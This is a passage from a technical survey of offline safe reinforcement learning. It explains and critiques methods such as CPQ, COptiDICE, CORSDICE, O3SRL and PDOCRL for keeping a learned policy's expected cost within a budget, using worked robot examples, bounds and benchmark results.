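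They tested the idea on two tasks in which a four-legged robot or a drone has to run fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. From each dataset they removed the over-budget runs that earned more than runs at the budget. This raised ε, as a fraction of the highest return, from −0.040 to 0.189 for the four-legged robot and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three offline algorithms that ignore cost. The average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for the first algorithm, 4.20 to 0.85 for the second and 1.08 to 0.28 for the third. Two of the six results on the reduced data were still slightly over budget, at 1.03 and 1.19.

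This is good evidence that removing tempting runs can make an ordinary algorithm safe. It supports the conjecture less strongly, because it compares only two values of ε per task and does not test whether algorithms with a constraint also do worse when ε is small.

The researchers note that values of ε are comparable only within one task, and that their analysis assumes some policy can reliably reproduce every recorded run. This assumption fails when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the robot's fast route costs 400 on one trip in ten and nothing on the others, so that its average cost is still 40. Nine tenths of the fast trips then appear on the plot with a reward of 10 and no cost. Both frontiers are 10, which gives no indication that "always fast" is 15 units over budget. Removing the costly trips would make the problem worse, because the fast route would then appear to cost nothing.

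Another assumption is that the program can get little more reward than the frontier while staying within budget. This may not hold if the budget applies to average cost. When the two routes always have costs of exactly 40 and 10, the best recorded trip within a budget of 25 has a reward of 6, but the best mixture, which uses each route half the time, has an average reward of 8.

### When staying close to the data is unsafe

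If a method limits how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy π_β, the critic mostly evaluates actions that are well covered by the data. But if those actions are unsafe, this limit conflicts with the cost budget.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *safe dataset mismatch*. It defines a *tempting* policy as one with a higher expected return than the best feasible policy. Such a policy must be over budget, because no feasible policy has a higher expected return than the best one. A *conservative* policy has a lower expected return and cost than the best feasible policy. A dataset is tempting or conservative if the policy that produced it is. These definitions use expected totals, whereas ε is based on comparing individual runs.

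Requiring a policy to stay close to the data can force it over the budget or reduce its reward, depending on the dataset. Suppose the robot's share of fast trips may differ from the share in the data by at most 20 percentage points. If 90% of the recorded trips were fast, the robot must take the fast route at least 70% of the time. Its expected cost is then at least 31, so no permitted policy meets the budget of 25. If only 10% of the recorded trips were fast, the robot can raise that share only to 30%, which gives an expected cost of 19 and a reward of 7.2 instead of 8.

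Many methods replace the limit on the policy's distance from the data with a penalty of fixed weight. A rising λ can then outweigh the penalty and move the policy away from the data, towards actions whose costs the critic estimates poorly.

Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off for rewards as a bound. If the program considers only the policies in a set Π, its eventual loss of return is at most

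γ / (1 − γ)² · [ C(Π) · δ + α(Π) · (1 − γ) / γ ].

Here δ is the average one-step error over the data, taking the worst policy in Π at each state. C(Π) is a concentrability coefficient for the whole set, and α(Π) measures how much is lost by excluding better policies. A larger set raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). If Π contains only the behaviour policy, C(Π) has its lowest value of 1, but no improvement is possible.

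They recommend restricting which actions the policy may use but letting it choose how often to use them. If 90% of the recorded trips were fast and 10% slow, the program could then choose the half-and-half mixture. Its coefficient is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the data cover it reasonably well. This only helps if the log contains some slow trips.

Yao and colleagues tested existing methods on six tasks with a budget of 20, using "tempting" datasets in which they left only sparse safe examples. Copying the data went over budget on every task, with normalised costs of 1.50 to 3.48. So did BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, two methods that combine closeness to the data with a Lagrange multiplier, with costs of 1.96 to 5.19 and 2.84 to 8.44. The researchers attribute these results to the pull towards unsafe behaviour. That may be only part of the cause, because BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than copying on four of the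 six tasks. A pull towards the data alone would not raise a policy's cost above that of the data, so reward-seeking combined with poor cost estimates probably contributed. Some of the differences are uncertain because each result comes from three training runs.

One remedy is to give the safe and rewarding runs more weight in training. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, this worked with a dataset that covered the whole range of behaviour but not with a "tempting" dataset, because the necessary runs were missing. Their own method generates new data instead.

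Conservative data cause a different problem because they may contain no violations for a cost critic to learn from. A policy that stays close to such data is safe but may achieve little reward, while one that moves away must rely on a critic trained without examples of violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* therefore adds a description of the constraint as a second source of information.

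Yao and colleagues also give a bound on how far the learned policy's expected cost can be from that of the best feasible policy, π*:

|J_C(π) − J_C(π*)| ≤ 2c_max / (1 − γ) · ( D_TV(d^D, d*) + E[ D_TV(π, π*) ] ).

c_max is the largest cost of a single step, and d^D and d* are the distributions of states in the data and under π*. D_TV is the total variation distance, used for both states and actions. The last term is the average, over the states that π* visits, of the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and both distances at 0.1, the limit is 40, which exceeds many safety budgets.

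The proof first establishes the bound with d^π, the learned policy's state distribution, and then replaces d^π with d^D. Yao and colleagues justify this step by asserting, without proof, that d^π generally lies between d^D and d*. This assumption can fail when the learned policy takes an out-of-distribution action. Suppose the data come from π* itself, which turns left at the start and then stays in a state with zero cost. The learned policy turns right instead and enters a state with a cost of 1 at every later step. The data match π* perfectly, so the first distance is zero. The policies differ only at the start, which makes up 1% of the discounted time, so the second distance is 0.01 and the bound is 2, while the true difference in cost is 99.

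## Offline penalties, pessimism and distribution correction

An offline program cannot run its current policy to measure the cost, but it can estimate that cost from the dataset and use the estimate to adjust the multiplier λ. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) built a complete procedure on this idea in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They treat the constrained problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize the Lagrangian, J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − κ), and the other chooses λ to minimize it.

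### A game between policy and multiplier

In each round, the program takes these steps:

1. Learn the best policy for the modified reward r − λc from the dataset.
2. Estimate that policy's return and expected cost from the same dataset.
3. Add the policy to a mixture of all the policies so far. To use the mixture, the robot draws one policy at random for each run.
4. Work out how much the two players could still gain by changing their choices, and stop if this gap is small.
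5. Otherwise, raise λ if the latest policy's estimated cost is over budget, and lower it if the estimate is under.

The estimates in step 2 come from *fitted Q evaluation*. In each pass, the program uses the previous pass's cost critic to compute a bootstrapped target for every record, then fits a new critic to these targets by regression. If the critic starts at zero, each pass adds one more step of future cost. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Step 1 uses *fitted Q iteration*, which differs only in taking the best-valued action in s′ instead of the action that π would choose.

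The delivery robot shows how the stopping rule works. Suppose the mixture takes the fast route on 60% of trips, the average λ so far is 0.15, and λ may not exceed 1. The mixture earns 8.4 at a cost of 28, which is 3 over budget. Setting λ to 1 would lower the Lagrangian to 5.4, while the best policy against λ = 0.15 would raise it to 8.25. The gap is 2.85, so the program continues. With an even mixture and an average λ of 4/30, both values are 8, so the gap is zero and the program stops. But every quantity in this calculation is an estimate, so a gap of zero means that the program has solved the estimated problem, and the solution may still be over budget in reality.

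Le and colleagues tested the procedure on a small grid with holes in the ice, using 5,000 recorded runs. They limited the probability of falling into a hole to 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the data. The learned policy stayed within the limit and reached the goal about as well as an online method trained without the limit. In a harder test, a simulated racing car had to limit both its braking and its distance from the centre of the lane. The training data were 94,000 records of camera images. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in early rounds but ended within both limits. Fitted Q evaluation also estimated costs in the racing task far more accurately than the other methods tested.

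Both datasets came from policies that took many random actions, so the data included the results of unusual actions by the driver or walker. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that the data cover whatever any sequence of policies might do. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) adapted the procedure to continuous actions and trained it on records from only two policies. It diverged on all three of their tasks, and they attributed this to errors in the estimated values of out-of-distribution actions.

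### A multiplier on methods that stay near the data

An obvious fix is to start from an offline algorithm that already avoids such actions. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a network to generate actions like those recorded in a given state, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest value under the reward critic. BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, sets no hard limit on the policy's actions but penalises a mismatch between samples of its actions and the recorded ones. The Lagrangian versions, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, add a cost critic and a multiplier, and benchmark implementations adjust the multiplier by PID control.

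The controller still holds the critic's estimate of the cost, not the true cost, at the budget. If the critic estimates the cost of the robot's fast route at 30 instead of 40, λ stops changing once the robot takes that route on 75% of trips, at a true cost of 32.5. Better controller gains would only bring the robot to this point sooner.

A designer couldn't detect the problem from the value of λ either. The two routes now tie when 4 = 20λ, so λ settles at 0.2, above the correct value of 4/30. The training curves would show a steady cost at the budget and a rather high penalty on cost, both of which look reassuring. In this case a stated budget of 20 would produce the correct half-and-half mixture, but the designer would need trial runs to find that out.

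The constraint and the budget also apply to different states. In Xu and colleagues' formulation of these methods, the constraint limits the cost critic's average over all recorded states, whereas the budget limits the cost of a whole episode from its starting state. If a policy accumulates a total cost of 40 at a steady rate over an episode of fixed length, with no discounting, its remaining cost averages about 20 over the states in that episode. Even with a perfect critic, the policy would satisfy the constraint for a budget of 25 despite exceeding that budget.

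The requirement to resemble the data can also conflict with the safety budget, for example when most recorded behaviour is unsafe. BEAR-Lag uses one multiplier for each requirement. Xu and colleagues found that the two multipliers rose in turn, each responding to violations caused by the other, until the reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged. Training only on the safe records would remove the conflict but would discard the most rewarding transitions, which the best policy may need to stitch together with safe ones.

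### Treating unseen actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues propose constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which gives out-of-distribution actions such a high estimated cost that the safety constraint excludes them. It has no separate requirement to stay near the data.

To recognise these actions, the program first trains a *conditional variational autoencoder* on the records. One network, the encoder, turns a state and action into a distribution over a short code. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training keeps the code distributions for recorded actions close to a standard bell curve. During policy training, the program samples several actions from the current policy and flags those whose code distribution differs from that curve by more than a threshold.

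The cost critic then minimises

E[ (Q_C(s, a) − target)² ] − α · E[ Q_C(s, a_out) ],

where a_out stands for the flagged actions. The first term is the usual fit to the records. The second raises the estimated cost of flagged actions, and α grows until their average reaches 1.5 times the budget. With a budget of 25, that is 37.5.

Xu and colleagues first tried to use this critic with an ordinary multiplier, and it worked poorly because the inflated costs spread to neighbouring actions. They therefore use the critic only as a yes-or-no test. The target for the reward critic becomes

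r + γ · 1[ Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ κ ] · Q(s′, a′),

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the next action passes and 0 if it fails. A failing action contributes no future reward, so earlier states gain nothing by leading to it. The policy is trained to maximise the same product of indicator and reward value.

The robot's shortcut across the unrecorded yard has a true cost of 50 and an initial estimate of 5. If the autoencoder flags the shortcut, the estimate rises to 37.5 and fails the test at 25. The shortcut also loses the reward that the critic had extrapolated beyond the yard, so the robot keeps to the road.

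Several features make the method overcautious:

- A harmless shortcut that nobody recorded gets the same 37.5 as the dangerous yard.
- The detector sometimes flags recorded actions by mistake. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason why CPQ's costs were sometimes well below the limit.
- The inflated cost also passes backwards through bootstrapping. While the policy still favours the yard, the street before the junction inherits 0.9 × 37.5 = 33.75, and the two streets before that inherit 30.4 and 27.3. All three fail the test although driving along them is free.
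- Each action must pass on its own. The robot's fast route costs 40, so CPQ always excludes it, even with perfect estimates. The robot earns 6 instead of the 8 that the budget allows on average.

CPQ can also produce an unsafe policy. It gives forbidden actions a value of zero, which is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as the paper assumes. If every step has a reward of −1, a forbidden action looks better than any permitted one. If every action in a state is forbidden, they all have a value of zero, so nothing steers the policy toward the least dangerous one. The detector is trained only on recorded actions, so its output for other actions is an extrapolation. CPQ also does not raise the estimated cost of an action that appears in the data without the rare accidents it can cause.

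The paper's theory does not resolve these cases. Its proof that flagged actions end up above the budget requires them to have some probability under the behaviour policy π_β, so it covers rare actions but not those the policy never takes. Its safety result shows only that the estimated cost will be within the budget, which implies a safe policy only where the estimate is at least as high as the true cost.

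In the original CPQ experiments, three simulated walking and running robots had to limit the torque on their joints. Half of the two million records for each robot came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe policy that earned more reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. In later tests with a budget of only 5, CPQ earned no reward on one task with a four-legged robot and exceeded twice the budget on one with a drone.

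*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions and lowers their estimated reward, but it keeps the multiplier. Its policy shifts probability towards actions with a high value of Q − λQ_C, so costly actions become less likely but not impossible. Guan and colleagues removed each form of pessimism in turn on four navigation tasks. Without pessimism about reward, the robots earned much less reward because the policy favoured actions whose value was overestimated. Without pessimism about cost, they earned as much or more but exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. Even with both forms of pessimism, VOCE struggled to stay within the limit on the button-pressing tasks when few of the recorded runs were safe.

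*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to models that generate actions as a sequence, adding a penalty based on reward and cost critics to their training. Its analysis assumes nearly deterministic systems, so it does not cover the rare accidents that are hardest to estimate.

### Correcting the data's occupancy measure

In all these methods, a critic has to value actions that the policy proposes. COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, avoids this by returning to the linear programme over occupancy measures. It describes a policy by the *correction*

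w(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / ρ_D(s, a),

the share of time that the policy spends on a state-action pair divided by the pair's share of the records. The largest such ratio is the concentrability coefficient. Once the program knows w, it can estimate any expected total by weighting the records. If 90% of the recorded trips were fast and 10% slow, an even mixture has corrections of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted cost is 0.9 × 0.56 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 25, as it should be.

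The objective is the return, written as an average per step, minus a penalty for departing from the data:

maximise E_D[ w(s, a) r(s, a) ] − η · E_D[ f(w(s, a)) ],

subject to the budget and the flow constraints. Here E_D is an average over the records, η sets the degree of pessimism, and f is a convex function that is zero at w = 1, such as ½(w − 1)².

Lee and colleagues give each state's flow constraint its own Lagrange multiplier, ν(s), and rearrange the Lagrangian so that the unknown transition probabilities appear only through the quantity

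e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[ ν(s′) ] − ν(s).

The recorded next states are samples of s′, so the program can estimate e from the data. The multiplier ν works like a value function and e like an advantage under the penalised reward. For fixed λ and ν, the best correction has a formula. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², it is

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/η).

With η = 2, a recorded action with an advantage of 3 gets a weight of 2.5, one with −1 gets 0.5, and one with −3 gets zero. The remaining problem is a single convex minimisation over λ and ν, which replaces three interdependent problems for the policy, the critics and the multiplier. It never requires the value of an action that is not in the data.

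For the robot with mostly fast records and η = 1, this gives the even mixture at λ ≈ 0.28. This is about twice the value in the original problem, 4/30, because the penalty on cost must also offset the pull towards the data.

The solution gives each record a weight w. Lee and colleagues then train the robot's policy by behavioural cloning, with each record weighted by w. Their network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent an even split between two routes. Small errors in cloning can still take the deployed policy into states absent from the weighted data.

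The formula for w uses the average of ν over possible next states, but each record contains only one next state. Using the value of ν at that state in place of the average is a further approximation, which biases the result unless the system is deterministic.

### An upper bound on the estimated cost

Lee and colleagues found that this basic version often exceeded its budget in use, because the weighted cost is still an estimate from limited records. COptiDICE therefore applies the budget to an upper bound, which is how high the estimated cost could go if the true distribution of records differed slightly from the observed one. It computes this bound by finding new record frequencies that maximise the weighted cost, stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the data, and satisfy the flow constraints. This in effect gives costly records extra weight, and λ is then adjusted using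 the higher cost estimate.

Suppose an action caused damage of 100 in a tenth of its records, so its estimated cost is 10. Leaving the flow constraints aside, ε = 0.01 allows the share of accidents to rise to about 14.5%, so the upper bound on the cost is about 14.5. A larger ε gives a more cautious policy. In a related method for evaluating a fixed policy, a particular choice of ε gives a proper confidence bound as the dataset grows. COptiDICE simplifies that calculation by holding w fixed, and treats ε as a setting to tune.

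The bound only reweights records already in the log. If none of them shows an accident, every reweighting has a cost of zero, so the upper bound is zero for any ε. The bound protects against having seen too few accidents of a known kind, but not against kinds of accident missing from the log.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small, randomly generated CMDPs, with a budget of 0.1 per step and between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, the basic version did better than a method that estimated the transition probabilities and solved the resulting linear programme, which severely violated the budget on small datasets. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, staying close to it was unsafe, and the basic version and all the other methods exceeded the budget. The version with the upper bound generally met the budget, but gave up reward when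 data were scarce. Results on simulated robots followed the same pattern, though with only five training runs each.

COptiDICE performed worse in later benchmarks, exceeding a budget of 5 on seven of eight tasks, by factors of 3 to 17.

### When better training breaks the cost estimate

The reward-only version of this method trained poorly on large problems, so researchers improved it with *semi-gradient* updates, which treat the value of the next state as a fixed target, as ordinary critics do. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with these updates, the weights no longer satisfy the flow constraints. They become a *policy correction*, π(a | s)/π_β(a | s), which measures how the choice of action has changed in each state but ignores any change in how often the policy reaches that state.

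This does little harm to behavioural cloning, which only needs the right actions in each state, but it makes the cost estimate badly wrong. In the side-street example, the new policy doubles both the robot's visits to the street and its rate of speeding there, so the true cost rises from 1 to 4. The policy correction accounts only for the speeding, so it doubles the cost and gives an estimate of 2. With a budget of 3, the program would lower λ when it should raise it.

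Kim and colleagues fix this by computing the missing factor, which is how often the new policy visits a state divided by that state's share of the data. They compute it by solving a second convex problem whose constraints are the flow equations. In the example, the factor for the side street is 2, and multiplying the original cost of 1 by 2 × 2 gives the correct value of 4. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for r − λc, computing the visit ratios, and adjusting λ with the corrected estimate.

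They checked the repair by estimating policies' returns on three simulated robots and comparing the estimates with the returns the policies actually achieved. The table gives the typical error (root mean square).

| Robot | Policy correction alone | With visit ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 |

These are errors in reward, but the same weights produce the cost estimate. The full method, CORSDICE, had an average normalised cost below 1 on all 38 benchmark tasks, while COptiDICE did so on far fewer. On ten tasks, CORSDICE's average was between 0.9 and 1, so some individual runs probably went over 1. Its average reward was also somewhat lower than COptiDICE's, as expected of a method that keeps to the cost limit.

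The visit ratios still only reweight recorded data, so they cannot account for what happens when the new policy enters a street that no record contains.

### Reducing the conflict between reward, cost and data

Other successors address the conflict that Xu and colleagues saw in BEAR-Lag. In *Don’t Trade Off Safety*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare the reward and safety gradients, the directions in which each objective would move the policy's parameters, at every step. If the angle between the gradients is less than 90°, the program averages them. If it is more, the program first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

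Suppose the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Their average, (0, 0.5), does not improve reward. The correction changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.25, 0.75). A small step in this direction improves both objectives, as estimated by the critics that supplied the gradients.

To keep the policy near the data, Guo and colleagues train a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples in small steps. It can represent several distinct habits, but it needs at least ten steps to produce an action, so they use it only in training, as a reference for a fast policy that draws each action from a single bell curve. Their penalty favours settling on one recorded habit over spreading across several. That suits a robot that must choose quickly, but it rules out the even mixture of two routes.

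The paper bounds the new policy's cost by the behaviour policy's cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. This bound does not support the paper's conclusion that the new policy will be at least as safe as the data. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the extra term is at least 1,400, while no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. If the behaviour policy was unsafe, even a tight bound would not show that the new policy is safe.

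Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with safety before reward. They train a conditional variational autoencoder that gives more weight to recorded actions with low cost for their state. Latent codes near the centre of the autoencoder's normal prior then decode into actions that are similar to those in the data and comparatively safe. A second network learns to choose codes that lead to high reward, but only within a small interval around that centre.

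The cost critic trains only on recorded actions, using an asymmetric error that pulls each state's cost estimate towards its lower-cost actions. For example, if a state's records are evenly divided between costs of 10 and 40, and overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, the estimate is 13 instead of 25. To weight an action, the method subtracts the action's cost from the state's estimate, multiplies the difference by a constant and takes the exponential. With a constant of 0.1, the action with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of the one with a cost of 40.

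The weakness is that an estimate of 13 is based on mostly low-cost actions from then on, while the second network selects actions for reward. The budget κ does not appear in these training objectives either. The designer controls safety through the width of the interval and the strength of the weighting, but cannot tell from the data which setting corresponds to a cost of 25.

### Choosing the multiplier from a short list

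*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) revisits the game of Le and colleagues and criticises it as slow and unstable. Each round involves training two policies to completion and running four policy evaluations, whose errors can build up from round to round.

Their method, O3SRL, restricts λ to a few fixed values, usually five between 0 and 5. In each round it draws one of them, takes ten training steps on the reward

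r − λ (c − (1 − γ) κ),

and updates the probability of drawing that value again. The factor (1 − γ)κ is the budget per step. Values of λ that give the policy a low penalised return become more likely, so when the policy is over budget the program draws high values more often. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method: it learns from the result of the option it tried and needs no estimate for the others. Chemingui and colleagues describe it as free of off-policy evaluation. It does without a separate procedure for that, but the update still needs an estimate of the current policy's penalised value, which the offline algorithm has to supply. A biased estimate can still mislead it.

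Of nine methods, only O3SRL kept its average cost within a budget of 5 on all eight tasks. Each average came from three training runs, and on one drone task the runs varied so much (a normalised cost of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18) that at least one was probably over budget. O3SRL exceeded a budget of 10 on one of seven further tasks.

To test how much the bandit contributed, the researchers also trained policies on another drone task with each of the five values of λ held fixed. At a budget of 5, the best safe fixed-λ policy earned a normalised reward of 0.47, against 0.49 for O3SRL. At a budget of 40, it earned 0.52, against 0.65 for O3SRL, so adjusting λ mattered more at the larger budget. Without trial runs, though, a designer could not have known which fixed value was safe.

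Choosing the upper limit on λ requires the same kind of knowledge. When the researchers lowered it from 5 to 2, the cost rose to 8 times the budget on one task and 13 times on another. Raising it to 10 brought both costs to zero but reduced the reward on the drone task from 0.49 to 0.37. The delivery robot is a counterexample to the paper's argument that restricting λ to any bounded range leaves the solution unchanged. If λ cannot exceed 0.1, the fast route always has the higher penalised value, 10 − 4 = 6 against 6 − 1 = 5, and the robot takes it on every trip at a cost of 40. The limit has to be at least 4/30. In a real problem, a designer could calculate a sufficient limit from a policy with a known margin below the budget, but with only offline data, that margin would also have to be estimated.

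## What can be guaranteed under partial coverage

Every offline method so far relies on a cost estimate that nobody can check with trial runs. Theorists ask how far the learned policy can be from the best feasible one, given the size and coverage of the dataset. A typical theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1 − γ) J(π̂) ≥ (1 − γ) J(π*) − ε  and  (1 − γ) J_C(π̂) ≤ (1 − γ) κ + ε,

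where π̂ is the learned policy and π* is the best feasible policy. Steier surveys guarantees of this kind, which theorists call *probably approximately correct*.

These limits are averages per step. With γ = 0.99 and a total budget of 25, an error of ε = 0.05 allows a total cost of 30 and a return 5 below the best. The probability δ accounts for randomness in data collection. With δ = 0.05, up to one dataset in twenty may lead to a policy outside these limits. The chance that a single trip goes over budget can be much higher than δ because the limits apply to averages.

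### From a small excess to none

A designer who cannot accept going 5 over a budget of 25 can train for a budget of 20 instead. If the theorem holds for the budget of 20, the true expected cost is at most 25.

Slater's condition ensures that some policy can meet the tighter budget, and it also limits the loss of return. Let π† be a policy whose cost is φ below the budget. To save η of the budget, we can replace the best policy with π† on a fraction η/φ of trips, which lowers the return by (η/φ)(J* − J(π†)). The delivery robot's slow route has a margin of 15, so saving 5 units means replacing a third of the trips, and the return falls from 8 to 7.33. If the margin were only slightly above 5, the same saving would mean replacing most of the trips, and the return would fall almost to that of the slow route.

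Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, prove that a smaller tightening is enough. With φ now measured per step, they tighten the budget by only φε per step and let the multiplier λ rise as high as 4/φ. This high limit on λ lets training penalize any excess over the tightened budget so heavily that less than φε remains. The learned policy therefore stays within the original budget and has a return within about ε of the best, using the same order of data as the approximate guarantee.

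This guarantee requires the data to cover both the best feasible policy and the best policy for a budget reduced by the full margin. For the robot, the second policy always takes the slow route, so a log with almost no slow trips would not meet this requirement. The theorem also gives the required number of records only up to an unstated constant, so a designer cannot use it to tell whether a particular log is large enough.

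### A primal-dual algorithm, step by step

Ko and colleagues' algorithm, PDOCRL, can adjust λ without estimating the costs of policies the data do not cover. Like COptiDICE, it weights each record by the correction w.

COptiDICE turns the finished weights into a policy by weighted cloning, and Ko and colleagues show that this last step can produce a bad policy even when the weights are accurate. Their contrived example has two states, only one of which affects the reward, and two candidate policies. The weights in the irrelevant state favour the bad policy and almost cancel the evidence from the other state. The good policy's remaining advantage shrinks like 1/n as the number of records n grows, but the random error shrinks only like 1/√n. Cloning therefore picks the bad policy at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset.

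PDOCRL instead treats the policy as a variable of its own. Written with a cost budget, its objective is

L̂ = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + (1/n) Σ w(s, a) [ r − λc + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a) ] + λ(1 − γ)κ.

The sum runs over the records, s₀ is the starting state, and Q(s, π) is the critic's average over the policy's actions in s. The program raises L̂ by changing w and π, and lowers it by changing Q and λ. Each round has four steps:

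1. Increase the weights of records whose bracket was positive in earlier rounds and decrease the others, keeping every weight between 0 and a limit C*.
2. Shift the policy towards actions that the previous critic rated highly, for example by multiplying each action's probability by exp(αQ(s, a)) and rescaling.
3. Choose the critic that makes L̂ as low as possible.
4. Compare the weighted cost of the records with the budget. If it is higher, set λ to its maximum of 1 + 1/φ. Otherwise, set λ to zero.

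For the robot, if the weights correspond to 60% fast trips, the weighted cost is 28 and the program sets λ to its maximum. At 40%, the cost is 22 and λ is zero. Setting λ uses only costs in the log, so it doesn't require estimating the cost of unrecorded routes. After many rounds, the program returns one of its policies at random.

Leaving sampling error aside, the proof depends on two properties of L̂. If w is the exact correction for π, the flow constraints make the terms in Q cancel, so L̂ equals the policy's true penalised value for any critic. If Q is the exact critic for π, the bracket averages zero at every state-action pair, so L̂ equals the true penalised value for any weights. Ko and colleagues apply the first property to the best feasible policy, which the data cover, and the second to the policies tried in training, which the data need not cover. Step 3 adds pessimism because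 a critic that overestimates a policy's value is not chosen when the true critic gives a lower L̂.

The second property requires the set of available critics to include the true critic of every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without it. An agent can go left to a steady reward, or go right to a junction where one turn leads to a larger reward and the other to nothing. The best policy goes left, so its weights are zero at the junction. A policy that goes right and then takes the wrong turn earns nothing, but it still passes as a solution because records from the junction have no weight and the set lacks the critic needed to detect the mistake.

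### How much data the theorem asks for

The error of PDOCRL shrinks in proportion to

C* / (φ(1 − γ)) · √(log N / n),

where N grows with the number of candidate weights, policies and critics. The paper gives the sum 1/φ + 1/(1 − γ) in place of 1/(φ(1 − γ)), but its proof assumes that critics never exceed 1/(1 − γ), while its own assumptions allow values up to (2 + 1/φ)/(1 − γ). With the larger limit, the sum becomes a product.

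In an earlier example, 1% of the robot's records showed the fast route, so C* was 50. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.15 per step and a permitted error of 0.05, the formula requires about 440 billion records, before including constants and the logarithm. With C* = 2, it still requires 700 million, while the power-station logs had at most two million.

Such a bound must hold for the hardest problem that fits the assumptions. Most problems need far less data, so the bound is more useful as a guide to how the data requirement scales. Halving the error takes four times as many records, and so does keeping the same error when C* doubles.

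Ko and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on eight simulated tasks. Its average normalised cost was below the budget of 1 on every task, but its average reward was only 0.30. A method that imitates only safe runs had an average reward of 0.52, and its average cost was also within budget. The neural-network version's reward was near zero or negative on three tasks. On two others, its cost varied so much between runs (0.86 ± 0.82 and 0.84 ± 1.01) that some runs probably exceeded the budget. When the researchers replaced the explicit policy with one extracted from the weights, the average cost rose from 0.30 to 1.96 and the reward became negative, which supports their case against extraction.

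### Two alternatives

Hong and Tewari assume a *linear MDP*, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Every policy's critic is then linear too, so the demanding condition on critics holds automatically. The algorithm works with d-dimensional variables, so it is efficient even with a huge number of states. It needs four times as much data to halve its error, compared with sixteen times for an earlier efficient method for linear problems without a budget. Suitable features are hard to find, however. The designer of a furnace controller, for example, does not start with a list of features in which the physics is linear.

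*Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider class of goals, where the objective and cost can be any convex functions of the occupancy measure. One example is imitating an expert's pattern of visits while avoiding certain states. The method relaxes both the flow constraints and the budget by small amounts that shrink like 1/√n. Without this slack, random error in the data could make the best policy look infeasible.

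Zhang and colleagues' method needs the behaviour policy π_β to extract a policy from the weights. The theorem assumes that π_β is known, but in their experiments they estimated it by counting actions in each state, which works on a grid of 64 squares but not with a hundred continuous sensor readings. On that grid, the method found a safe path to the goal even from completely random data, while COptiDICE needed data mostly from a good policy.

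The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. B is the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues allow, and it must be at least C*. The last row gives the rate they attribute to Le and colleagues' earlier method, a game between policy and multiplier.

| Method | Data must cover | Main modelling assumption | Records for error ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Best feasible policy | Critics of all candidate policies available | C*² log N / (φ²(1 − γ)²ε²) | Repeated standard optimisation steps |
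| Hong and Tewari | Best feasible policy | Linear in d known features | C*² d³ / (φ²(1 − γ)²ε²) | Efficient, in d dimensions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best feasible policy | A matching test function for every set of weights | B² log N / ((1 − γ)²ε²) | Gradient steps, then extraction using π_β |
| Le and colleagues | Every policy | Critics closed under the recursion | 1 / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ε²) | Repeated regression |

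### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

PDOCRL and the linear method take C* as an input, but C* describes how well the data cover the best feasible policy, which is the policy the program is meant to find. If the designer of the robot's controller guesses 20 when the true value is 50, the correct weights lie outside the permitted range and the theorem no longer applies. A cautious guess of 200 keeps the theorem valid but requires 16 times as much data as the true value would. The margin φ has the same problem because it depends on the true cost of a policy that may never have been run.

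All three theorems also assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution. A power station that logs its state every 20 to 30 seconds produces long stretches of nearly identical records. If 100 consecutive records carried only as much information as one independent record, a log of two million records would be equivalent to 20,000 independent ones, and the error would be ten times larger than the formula gives. The distribution also drifts as operators change their habits and equipment wears.

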